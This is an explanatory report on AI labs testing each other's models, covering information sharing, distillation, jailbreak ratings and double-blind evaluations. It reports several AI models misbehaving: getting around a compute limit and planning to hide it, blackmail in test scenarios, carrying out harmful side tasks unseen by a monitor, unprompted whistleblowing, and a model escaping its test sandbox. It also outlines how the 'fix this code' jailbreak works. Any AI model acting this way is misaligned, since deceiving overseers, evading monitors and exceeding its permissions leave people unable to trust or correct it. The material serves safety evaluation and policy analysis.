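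Claude's visible reasoning was useful in these tests. In one scenario, Opus 4 got around a fixed limit on computing power. When someone confronted it about the change, it planned in its reasoning to explain the situation "without directly admitting to config manipulation". OpenAI found Opus 4 harder to monitor than o3 because it often avoided words associated with lying, while o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie. Both models also sometimes wrote that they might be in a test, a problem that Apollo later found to be much larger in GPT-6 Astra.

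Anthropic published no scores for deception or self-preservation from its auditing agent. The agent often failed to set up the scenarios properly, and the judge lost track of the consequences of the model's actions. In the hand-built scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with those of the other models. Bowman and colleagues think these tests are best treated as proof that all the models will do such things under certain prompts, not as a ranking.

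The Claude models looked worse than OpenAI's on SHADE-Arena because they succeeded much more often at carrying out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. (VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* attributes this test to both companies, but only Anthropic's report describes running it.) Anthropic attributed most of the difference to the models' general ability under its own set-up, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns and so could have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular.

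Anthropic had a similar problem in its auditing experiments. It tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, which handled tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its findings about misuse and flattery. In a sabotage test, however, a model that struggles with unfamiliar software will look safer than it is. A rival testing an unreleased model would know it even less well and have less time to notice these errors.

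Anthropic turned Claude's extended reasoning off for the auditing agent's tests, whereas OpenAI left it on by default. Opus 4 behaved worse with reasoning on in OpenAI's deception scenarios, so readers can't simply combine the two reports' results. Both companies said they were not aiming for exact comparisons. The scores are for models from mid-2025, which both labs have since replaced several times.

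### Did the labs learn anything new?

Musk's case for peer testing depends on rivals finding faults that the developer has missed. The exchange offers limited support for this. OpenAI wrote that it had already seen o3's strong results in its own tests, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. A company has an obvious reason to say this about a competitor's findings, but the claim is plausible, since users had been complaining about flattery for months.

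OpenAI did see value in the tests of less familiar areas, such as whistleblowing. In a simulated drought, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply and discovered that luxury hotels were getting more than 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to reverse its changes, it emailed reporters. Nobody had told it to, but the auditing agent had planted a file of press contacts for it to find. All the models occasionally did this kind of thing, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest.

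Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but it did not name a fault that was new to it. Neither report describes a serious danger that the model's developer had overlooked. Bowman and colleagues were also somewhat reassured that the models had been in use for a while, which made major surprises unlikely, but an unreleased model has no such record of use.

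Each developer decided for itself what to do about the findings and assessed its own improvements. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better on flattery and misuse. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on flattery.

The two companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought more standard tools would make future rounds easier. It added that independent evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI, were particularly useful for this kind of work. Anthropic was glad to have taken part but expected closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better, and it had been preparing several of its own for release.

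### The access dispute and what came after

Relations between the two companies worsened between the testing and the publication. On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Its spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. He called this a direct violation of the terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

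OpenAI said it had been using the API to measure its progress. Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, called it "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems for benchmarking and safety. She said Anthropic's decision to block OpenAI's access was disappointing and that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access in return, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relays a WIRED report.

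The two accounts are partly compatible. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. A lab can use the same comparison to judge whether its model is safe enough and whether its product is good enough to beat a rival's. Anthropic would have found it hard to allow one use and block the other based on the queries alone.

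Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Either way, Anthropic could withdraw a competitor's access on its own authority. In June, it had already cut most of the access of Windsurf, a coding company, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it.

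The two labs published their results later that month despite the dispute, a contrast that Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* also pointed out. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped to arrange the exercise, called for more testing between labs. He said the industry had to work out how to set a standard for safety and collaboration despite the billions of dollars invested and the "war for talent, users, and the best products". OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, which summarises his interview with TechCrunch, says the labs opened up closely guarded models. That is an overstatement, because paying customers could already use all of them.

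Some researchers have compared models from more companies without such an exchange. In 2025 Anthropic described a paper led by participants in its fellowship programme and written with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Such work can reveal a lot about models already on sale, but it gives no lab a right to see a competitor's unreleased models.

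OpenAI and Anthropic's later deal to test each other's models fell through. It is unclear whether they have repeated the 2025 exchange in another form, or whether any labs have completed an exchange that included an unreleased model.

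## What members of the Frontier Model Forum share, and what they do not

OpenAI and Anthropic already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a standing body for exchanging safety information, but they had to make a special arrangement to test each other's models in 2025. The Forum runs a private channel in which six companies can warn one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities. Members do not use it to look for problems in one another's unreleased models.

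### Members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum had announced no further members by September 2026, so xAI, which was not a member in July, probably had not joined. Of the eight or nine companies on Musk's list, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are members.

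To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, and must publicly acknowledge the risks they pose. It also needs a safety review process that can delay or suspend a launch, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, though the company runs that process itself. Members promise to fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted, $3 million would buy 30 to 60 of the unpublished software flaws he needed for a harder cybersecurity test. All six board members work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs.

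The Forum also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, financed by the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund pays for outside research, including a 322-question test by SecureBio of whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

### The 2025 agreement

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover. Before that, the Forum had helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement gave members a way to share information they might never publish.

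It covers three categories of information, which the Forum still lists on its *FMF Information Sharing* page. The table pairs each category with a 2026 case that seems to fit.

| Category | What it covers | A case that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 |
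| Threats | People trying to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and their methods | Users who harvest a model's answers to build a copy |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting autonomously | Mythos completing both of UK AISI's simulated hacking courses |

The last category matters most for unreleased models. If a lab finds during training that its model can break into well-defended networks, it could tell its rivals, who could then look for the same ability in their own models. The Forum does not limit the category to released models in its public descriptions, but it also does not say that a member must share such a finding, or how soon. The other members would have to take the developer's word for what the model can do, because they could not run it themselves.

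### How a jailbreak would pass through the channel

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, has described how Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked. The researchers gave the model code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code" (Kahn, *Fix this code*, 2026). The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weak points.

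Under the agreement, either Amazon or Anthropic could have submitted these prompts, but neither had to, and only the other members could have received them. The Forum says it brings together the teams who build defences against these risks, so the prompts should reach safety and security engineers. It has not said publicly whether every member gets every item, whether a company can choose who sees its submission, or whether someone who finds a flaw in a rival's model must tell that rival first.

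The Forum has built what it calls a legal and technical architecture to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has published few details of how this works.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine ways a recipient may use shared information, all of them for safety or security. A Google engineer who received the "fix this code" prompts could try them on Gemini, add them to a test suite, train a model to handle them better or adjust the company's monitoring. She could not use them to make Gemini better at programming. That rule would be hard to enforce, since she can't forget what she has read about a rival's model.

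The nine uses do not explicitly include warning customers or a government. Musk's July proposal depends on rivals giving such warnings when a developer ignores a serious danger. A company that learned of the danger through the Forum might not be free to disclose it, though the full agreement may contain exceptions that the brief omits.

The Forum also describes no duty to act, so a member that receives a jailbreak apparently does not have to test it, fix anything or report back. If the jailbreak worked on the recipient's own model and the recipient did nothing, the sender might never find out.

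### What members have exchanged

The Forum first reported results publicly in February 2026. Its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum promised to say more about this work later in the year.

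The update contains no counts or individual cases. In its May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example. It still described the exchange as a pilot among the six companies.

These claims are plausible because models from different labs often share weaknesses, as the past-tense questions in the 2025 exchange suggested. A collection of jailbreaks from one lab would give another lab's engineers many attacks to try on their own models. But the only evidence that sharing has made models safer comes from the Forum, whose members fund it and fill its board.

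The best-documented use of the channel is detecting distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the sharing said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

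Distillation is both a safety problem and a commercial one. The copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and US officials have estimated that distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person familiar with their findings. A lab loses very little by telling rivals that someone is copying its model, but it risks more by telling them that its safeguards have failed. Members' willingness to share information about copying is therefore weak evidence that they share information about failed safeguards.

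The same work is also hard to reconcile with Musk's plan. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities in this way. Forum members may be trying to keep out some of the Chinese companies Musk wants as testers.

The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI would be an obvious candidate, but the Forum did not name any companies, and its news list up to September includes no such arrangement.

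### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum distinguishes its information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. In its May brief, it describes information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prepare for risks. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that a defined event has happened, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected developer usually leads.

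In the Fable case, passing the prompts to other labs would have been information sharing, and blocking the technique was incident response. Amazon's calls to officials came closest to reporting, but as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out, there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government should act.

The Forum argues that information sharing should be kept separate from incident reporting, because companies will share less if sharing exposes them to legal duties. This seems right for near misses. An engineer who notices a model probing the limits of its test environment should be able to tell colleagues at other labs that afternoon, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether it must also be reported to a regulator. In slides for a government workshop two days after the brief, the Forum said that it was not involved in mandatory incident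 reporting.

The Forum also advises governments on how to write reporting rules. It recommends precise definitions, time for thorough analysis before a report is due, and input from the companies that would have to report. Following this advice could well get regulators better reports, but it would also give the Forum's members fewer reports to file and more time to file them, so legislators should probably consult other sources too.

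Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said in written testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about frontier AI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports for them, but keeps the channel its members use to share information private.

Meserole argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone, because they continued a trend visible for nearly two years. He thought policymakers had been slow to notice. He recommended strengthening existing channels, including those between individual labs and CAISI, rather than creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when information that companies give to agencies might become public.

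The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures. But his advice against creating new channels comes fairly close to doing so, and it would suit the companies that control the existing ones. The Fable dispute broke out about a week after he testified. Any information shared through the existing channels did not prevent or settle it.

### What the channel can't do

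The companies do not share unreleased models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, so rivals learn of a fault in one only if its developer has found it. Information sharing therefore does not help catch the faults developers miss, which were Musk's reason for peer testing. It could still save several labs from having to find the same fault separately, which may help quite a lot when each has only a week or two to test before a launch.

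None of the Forum's public documents describes a power to delay a release, inspect a member's safety work or penalise a company that ignores a warning. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to launch a separate standards organisation by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

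The Forum has good reasons to keep the contents of its channel secret. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until every affected lab has dealt with it, and some of the test material would be dangerous to publish at any time. Companies would also stop contributing if they expected their submissions to lead to fines or lawsuits, or to be used in a rival's advertising. This last concern is realistic, given how little OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other during their dispute over access to Claude.

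Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Forum matters. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, one commenter noted that some industry bodies are powerful and independent while others are little more than publicity, and had "no idea" where the Forum stood. The commenter asked about its staff, its budget and whom it answers to. The annual report answers the last two questions. The budget is $3 million, and the Forum reports to a board of people from the companies it is meant to help keep safe.

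The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the jailbreaks than to basic statistics about them. The Forum could publish how many items members submitted in a year, how many of the six companies contributed, and how long recipients typically took to fix a confirmed flaw. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these numbers. The Forum has already worked out a similar approach for biological safety tests, with one tier of results for the public, one for trusted experts and one kept private.

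### The incidents of summer 2026

The Fable jailbreak should have been an ideal case for the Forum's channel, since Amazon and Anthropic were both members and jailbreaks are the first example the Forum gives of a vulnerability. But Axios's description of the calls to the administration does not mention the Forum, and neither does Anthropic's own account. Kahn reports that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell how long the two companies had to settle the matter privately.

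The channel might not have helped much, since Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. The two companies needed a third opinion on its severity, and the other members could have supplied part of one by trying the same prompts on their own models. Anthropic later ran this comparison itself and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It published these results on June 30, when the model had been offline for more than two weeks. Results from Google or OpenAI in the first day or two would have come sooner, and from companies that were not defending their own product.

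Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter interrupts more harmless coding work. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

The dispute did lead to a shared method for judging jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. In its July draft, Anthropic proposed rating a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

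- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can someone discover or obtain it?

The answer to the first question can determine the rating by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner finds it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Fable jailbreak would also rate at or near zero. However, Anthropic wrote this scale just after the government had shut down its model over that jailbreak.

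A version from the Forum is therefore useful. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which probably came out in September or early October 2026, uses almost the same four criteria. The announcement includes endorsements from executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no statement from Meta. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21.

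If they do, arguments like the one over Fable should be shorter. But the Forum's announcement sets no deadline for fixing a serious jailbreak and does not say who decides when two members disagree about a rating. Anthropic has promised, for itself only, to begin work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks.

There is even less evidence that the channel was used in the Hugging Face break-in. By September the Forum had listed no publication about the break-in, and its one new brief since then was about AI agents and biological tools. Hugging Face is not a member, so OpenAI could not have warned it through a members-only channel. OpenAI could have told the other five companies how its models got out of the test environment, so that they could check their own test environments for the same weakness, but the channel's confidentiality would also hide that exchange.

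## Why a lab may refuse to show rivals an unreleased model

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about faults, but a warning reveals much less than access to the model does. A rival with access could copy the model, learn about it before customers do, let it leak, or write an unfair report. Running the tests could also reveal some of the rival's own secrets.

Labs have stated only some of these concerns in public, and mostly in other disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained at length about copying, and OpenAI has cited danger as a reason to restrict a model's hacking abilities. Google has acknowledged that evaluators need to protect their test questions. The worries about launch plans and biased reviewers are mostly inferences from how the companies compete.

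### Copying a model through its answers

To distill a model, a developer chooses an ability, such as writing software, and prepares thousands or millions of prompts that require it. The developer sends these to the stronger model (the "teacher"), saves the answers and discards the poor ones. It then trains its own model (the "student") on the rest, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answer to each prompt. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* explains that the student can reach a competitive level this way with much less computing power. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

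The teacher model can also score the student model's attempts at a task, and the copier then trains the student towards the attempts that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies now combined several such methods.

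The table lists the campaigns that Anthropic says it found. The Alibaba figure comes from Business Standard's article.

| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning |

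Google reported one distillation campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In late September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

All these claims come from the companies that say they were the victims. Alibaba has denied wrongdoing, and nobody has independently verified the allegations against it. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. The counts don't show how much any student model improved.

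A safety test needs far fewer answers than the larger campaigns collected. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic's auditing agent collected at most 52,000 replies from any one model. The Alibaba campaign allegedly averaged about 4.5 million exchanges a week from April 22 to June 5, 2026, a rate that would produce 52,000 in under two hours. But the audit was about a third the size of the DeepSeek campaign, so a week of testing could still give a rival useful training data, particularly if it concentrated on one skill.

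The data would be more valuable if the rival could read the model's raw reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek had to ask Claude for a substitute and Moonshot tried to reconstruct it. Apollo wants evaluators to have raw reasoning in bulk when they test partly trained models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo accepts that this puts the developer's intellectual property at some risk. The report says Apollo suggests keeping the material on machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them.

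Refusing early access may not protect a model for long, because most models are on sale within weeks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival willing to break the rules can start copying on launch day, so early access would gain it only a week or two. Chinese labs would gain more, since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, as would any rival that got to test abilities the developer never planned to sell.

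### Would access logs expose a copier?

Musk's answer to the risk of copying is that distillation should be easy to spot in the access logs, according to 李's transcript.

Anthropic found the February campaigns partly this way. It saw variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability, from accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. But much of its investigation went into identifying who was behind the fake accounts. In a peer test, the developer would already know who was sending the prompts and would only have to work out their purpose.

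A safety test can be hard to tell apart from distillation. OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test, for example, repeated the same questions in many forms, as distillation does. Labs also test how well a model works on its own by giving it long programming tasks with tools, which use the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted from Claude. A rival could collect training data by running a thorough test and keeping the transcripts.

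The developer could not tell from its logs what the rival did with the model's answers, such as whether the rival's safety team passed them to the people training its next model. Developers already have a similar problem with copiers who buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is much harder to catch than a direct attack.

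Musk's answer therefore works for large thefts but not for small ones. A rival that sent four million prompts in a week would stand out, but the developer could prevent that more simply by capping the number of queries. For queries below the cap, the developer would have to rely on the rival's promise not to train on the transcripts.

xAI's record makes such a promise less convincing. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and treated this as standard practice in the industry, according to Gadget Review's *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models While Suing Them*. OpenAI took his testimony as an admission that xAI had broken its terms of service.

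OpenAI cited the testimony in August when it announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool. SpaceX had just completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, in a deal that Shah and Kalia of Reuters put at $60 billion. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and that Cursor would get no future models.

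Analysts have also inferred a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI now uses access to its models as a way to compete, and that it has strengthened Codex, its own programming tool. Both explanations could be true. Either way, OpenAI is unlikely to let xAI test a model before launch if it won't sell that model to Cursor afterwards.

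### Launch plans and weak points

Even a rival that copied nothing would learn from a week with an unreleased model that a launch was near, how the model compared with its own and which tasks the model failed. It could then bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or prepare advertising about the failures. Even a week's warning could be valuable, because four of the labs on Musk's list released models within about a month in summer 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted.

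Early access might also affect how carefully the rival tests its own models. A lab that learns it is about to fall behind may rush its next release and shorten the safety tests, while one that finds its competitor's model weaker than expected may feel able to take longer. It is hard to say which would happen more often.

Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to stating this concern when, according to Reuters' sources, they sought to protect trade secrets by controlling what outside evaluators publish. They would have more reason to worry if the evaluator were a rival.

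A rival could limit the problem by giving the work to a small team barred from discussing it with product staff. It could also agree to report only faults, without comparing the model with its own. But the developer could not easily check that the team kept quiet, and the 2025 dispute over Claude showed how hard it is to separate safety testing from product research. Companies that learn each other's launch plans may also face legal trouble under competition law.

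### More ways for a dangerous model to leak

In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time and gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of the model, GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. OpenAI was restricting customers' access rather than responding to Musk, but the same reasoning applies to rivals.

If seven rivals tested the unrestricted model, an intruder would have seven more companies to break into. If each company had a hypothetical 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model during the test, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, for every model tested.

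How bad a leak would be depends on the type of access. Musk asked only for API access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer can cancel a stolen login, but nobody can recall stolen weights, so API access avoids the worst kind of leak. An intruder could still do a lot of damage with an unrestricted Astra in a few hours.

The rival also has to contain the model while testing it. The rival's harness would give the model tools and a sandbox, and sandboxes have failed before, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Under Musk's scheme, a lab's model could attack someone from a competitor's computers, and the two companies would then have to argue over who was responsible.

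The developer could reduce this risk by running the sandbox itself, but then it could watch the rivals' tests. It could also give rivals only the version with safeguards and reserve the unrestricted one for government testers. That would be safer, but rivals could no longer measure the model's most dangerous abilities.

### When would a rival review honestly?

A simple game with invented payoffs can show when a lab does better by reviewing honestly than by exaggerating or understating a rival's faults.

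Two labs review each other's new model in every round. Each review affects both labs.

| Type of review | Effect on the reviewer | Effect on the reviewed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1 | +2 |
| Easy pass | 0 | +3 |
| False alarm | +2 | −2 |

An honest review takes work and helps the other lab fix its model's faults. The reviewer can avoid that work by passing the model without scrutiny, but this gets the other lab to market sooner, and the public bears most of the harm from any missed fault. A false alarm benefits the reviewer by delaying its competitor.

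A lab's payoff for the round is the sum of the effects of the review it writes and the one it receives. If both labs are honest, each gets −1 + 2 = 1. In a single round, though, a false alarm is the best choice whatever the other lab does, because it gives the reviewer 2. Both labs therefore raise false alarms and end up with 0, the same as if they had never joined the scheme.

Repeating the game gives the labs a reason to be honest. Let δ be the chance that another round follows, and suppose that a lab quits permanently if its rival raises a false alarm. If both stay honest, each has an expected total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A lab that raises a false alarm against an honest reviewer gets 2 + 2 = 4 once, then nothing. Honesty is therefore at least as good a choice when δ is 75% or more.

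However, two labs that give each other easy passes get 3 per round instead of 1. This arrangement is also more stable, because it can last with δ as low as 40%. A lab that receives an easy pass has no reason to complain, so the threat of quitting prevents false alarms but not leniency.

Publishing the reviews would discourage false alarms, because the developer would have a strong reason to disprove them in public. Suppose a false alarm then lowers its author's reputation by 2 on average, and an easy pass lowers it by only 1, because nobody notices an easy pass unless the fault comes to light later. Honest reviewing would then require a δ of only 50%, but easy passes would still be more advantageous.

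A neutral referee could catch both by repeating some of the tests. Suppose it detects half of all dishonest reviews and penalizes each one it detects by 8, so that the average penalty for a dishonest review is 4. Honesty is then the best choice even in a single round.

| Rules | Both honest, per round | Both easy, per round | δ needed to deter false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 1 | 3 | 75% |
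| Published reviews | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Neutral referee | 1 | −1 | 0% |

In a voluntary scheme, the referee might struggle to collect payment, because a lab that owes 8 can leave. Staying is better for the lab only if future rounds are worth more than 8 to it, which, with honest reviews, requires a δ above about 89%. Relations between labs may not be that stable, given that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude within weeks of testing OpenAI's models.

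With more than two labs, the organisers could draw reviewers by lot so that no lab reviews its own reviewer, which would make it harder for labs to trade favours. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, has suggested a similar rule for paid audits, under which "auditees can pay but not select".

The 2025 exchange offers a little evidence that rivals can be fair, since OpenAI reported that its own grader had given Claude unfairly low scores. But the models were already on sale, so OpenAI could not have delayed a launch by keeping quiet about the error, and both labs knew the results would be public.

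### Protecting the reviewer's tests

When a reviewer sends prompts through a rival's API, the rival can read them. If the prompts get into the rival's training data, even by accident, its next model may do well on those prompts only because it has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024) as finding strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. The prompts could also reveal which attacks the reviewer knows about and which problems it has found in its own models.

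Google DeepMind tried a possible solution with several partners in August 2026. Two outside bodies, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method could be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

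The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, and they decide in advance who receives the results. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and each side checks that the fingerprint matches the approved software before sending in its encrypted material.

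This is harder when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. The pilot did not fully achieve this, because Gemini depended on Google's unpublished functions and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI accepted that it could not check all of the code. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint report, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing to some extent.

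Enclaves can have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited one that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model tampered with its sandbox, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The pilot did not test this idea, and the WhatsApp flaw is a reason for caution about it.

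The pilot was still a big advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit whose software managed both trials. But Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model that had been on sale for over a year, and it ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many connected chips, a setup Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

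The method suits a fixed list of questions much better than open-ended testing. AVERI could load its prompts, run them and grade the answers later. A tester looking for unknown problems reads one answer before choosing the next question and may need to write new code during the test, which both sides would have to approve. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5% and identify legal agreements and code review as already the main bottleneck.

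A rival could instead load an automated investigator, such as Anthropic's auditing agent, that chooses its own questions inside the enclave. The rival would also have to load its own model to run the investigator, which would require more chips and more code to approve. Tests that involve the open internet would be harder still, because the enclave depends on strict limits on what can leave it.

Double-blind testing would also undermine Musk's reply about copying, because a developer that can't see the prompts or responses can't search them for signs of distillation. The two sides could approve code that releases only scores, but then the reviewer couldn't read the transcripts, and reading transcripts is how OpenAI noticed its grader's mistakes. A strict cap on the number of prompts is probably a better compromise, because it limits copying without requiring anyone to read the conversations.

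The reviewer would still have to give up some secrets whenever it found a fault. AVERI sent Google its results in a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. But to fix a specific jailbreak, a developer would probably need to see the prompts that caused it, and the reviewer could then no longer rely on those prompts for secret tests.

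## What competition law allows rival labs to agree

A lab that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival is about to sell and roughly when. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what rivals may tell each other about such plans and what they may agree to do about them. Customers benefit when each lab has to guess its rivals' plans and tries to release first. If labs know one another's launch dates, or agree to wait, they can all take longer or charge more.

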